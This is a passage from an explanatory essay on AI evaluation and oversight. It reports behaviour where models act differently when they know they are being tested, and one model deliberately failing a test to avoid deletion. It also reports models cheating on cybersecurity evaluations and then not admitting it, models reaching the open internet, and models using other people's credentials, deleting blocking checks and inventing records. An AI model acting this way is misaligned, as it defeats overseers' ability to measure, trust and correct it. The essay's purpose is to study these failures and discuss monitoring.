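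*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick forum study, found a stronger reaction in a newer model. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one trap, but in only 7% with one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also gives a clue to the purpose of the test, so the result fits with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

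A model could hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats this as a possibility in tests of dangerous capabilities, whether a person instructs the model to fail or the model chooses to. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes one model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

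Asking the model, or reading its reasoning, is a weak safeguard. IAPS cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it suspected a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

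Cheating can also make results too high. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute gave five leading models 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. When asked, they admitted it less than half the time. An automated judge that saw only the final answer would have counted some of this cheating as skill.

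### Where people are still needed

Machines can already do most of the work of generating and running tests and sorting the results. The AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its test runs. It revised the monitor several times and used examples that people had found by hand to measure how much cheating the monitor missed. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

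People are least able to keep up with the sorting. After Claude models had mistakenly reached the open internet during four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. At a minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a reviewer that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time. Hiding a few dozen invented incidents among the transcripts could test the reviewer more thoroughly.

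The 2025 systems used GPT-4o and o4-mini as scientists, and much stronger models have since replaced both. OpenAI now gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for failures. According to Infobae, they have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. These findings concern real conduct and go well beyond the puzzles that GPT-4o invented for itself. An automated tester could also help specialists such as pharmacists, most of whom lack prompting skill, by retrying a failed task with better instructions or a higher step limit.

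Programs can now also confirm more answers without an expert, as with the seeds behind the NIST curves. The most novel answers that no program can check still need the scarcest experts, such as the researchers who judged the agents' work in the Princeton experiment. A calibrated judge would have had no earlier answers to learn from in that experiment.

People also still have to decide what matters, because a limited budget forces a choice between testing for caste bias, errors in medical advice and help with hacking, and the right choice depends on whom the evaluation is meant to serve. Lack of knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. A current model asked which prejudices to test for in India would very likely name caste, but a developer's auditor agents look for what the developer has told them to look for.

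Automation would move the Lisbon lawyers' expense from writing tasks to checking them. Suppose a model drafts the tasks almost for free, but only a fifth of the drafts are worth keeping, as in DRBench Pro. The lawyers would have to review 500 drafts to get 100 good tasks. At an hour each, that would cost $50,000, which is $20,000 more than doing all the work themselves. They would save money only if they averaged less than 36 minutes per draft, or if another model could reliably remove most of the bad drafts first.
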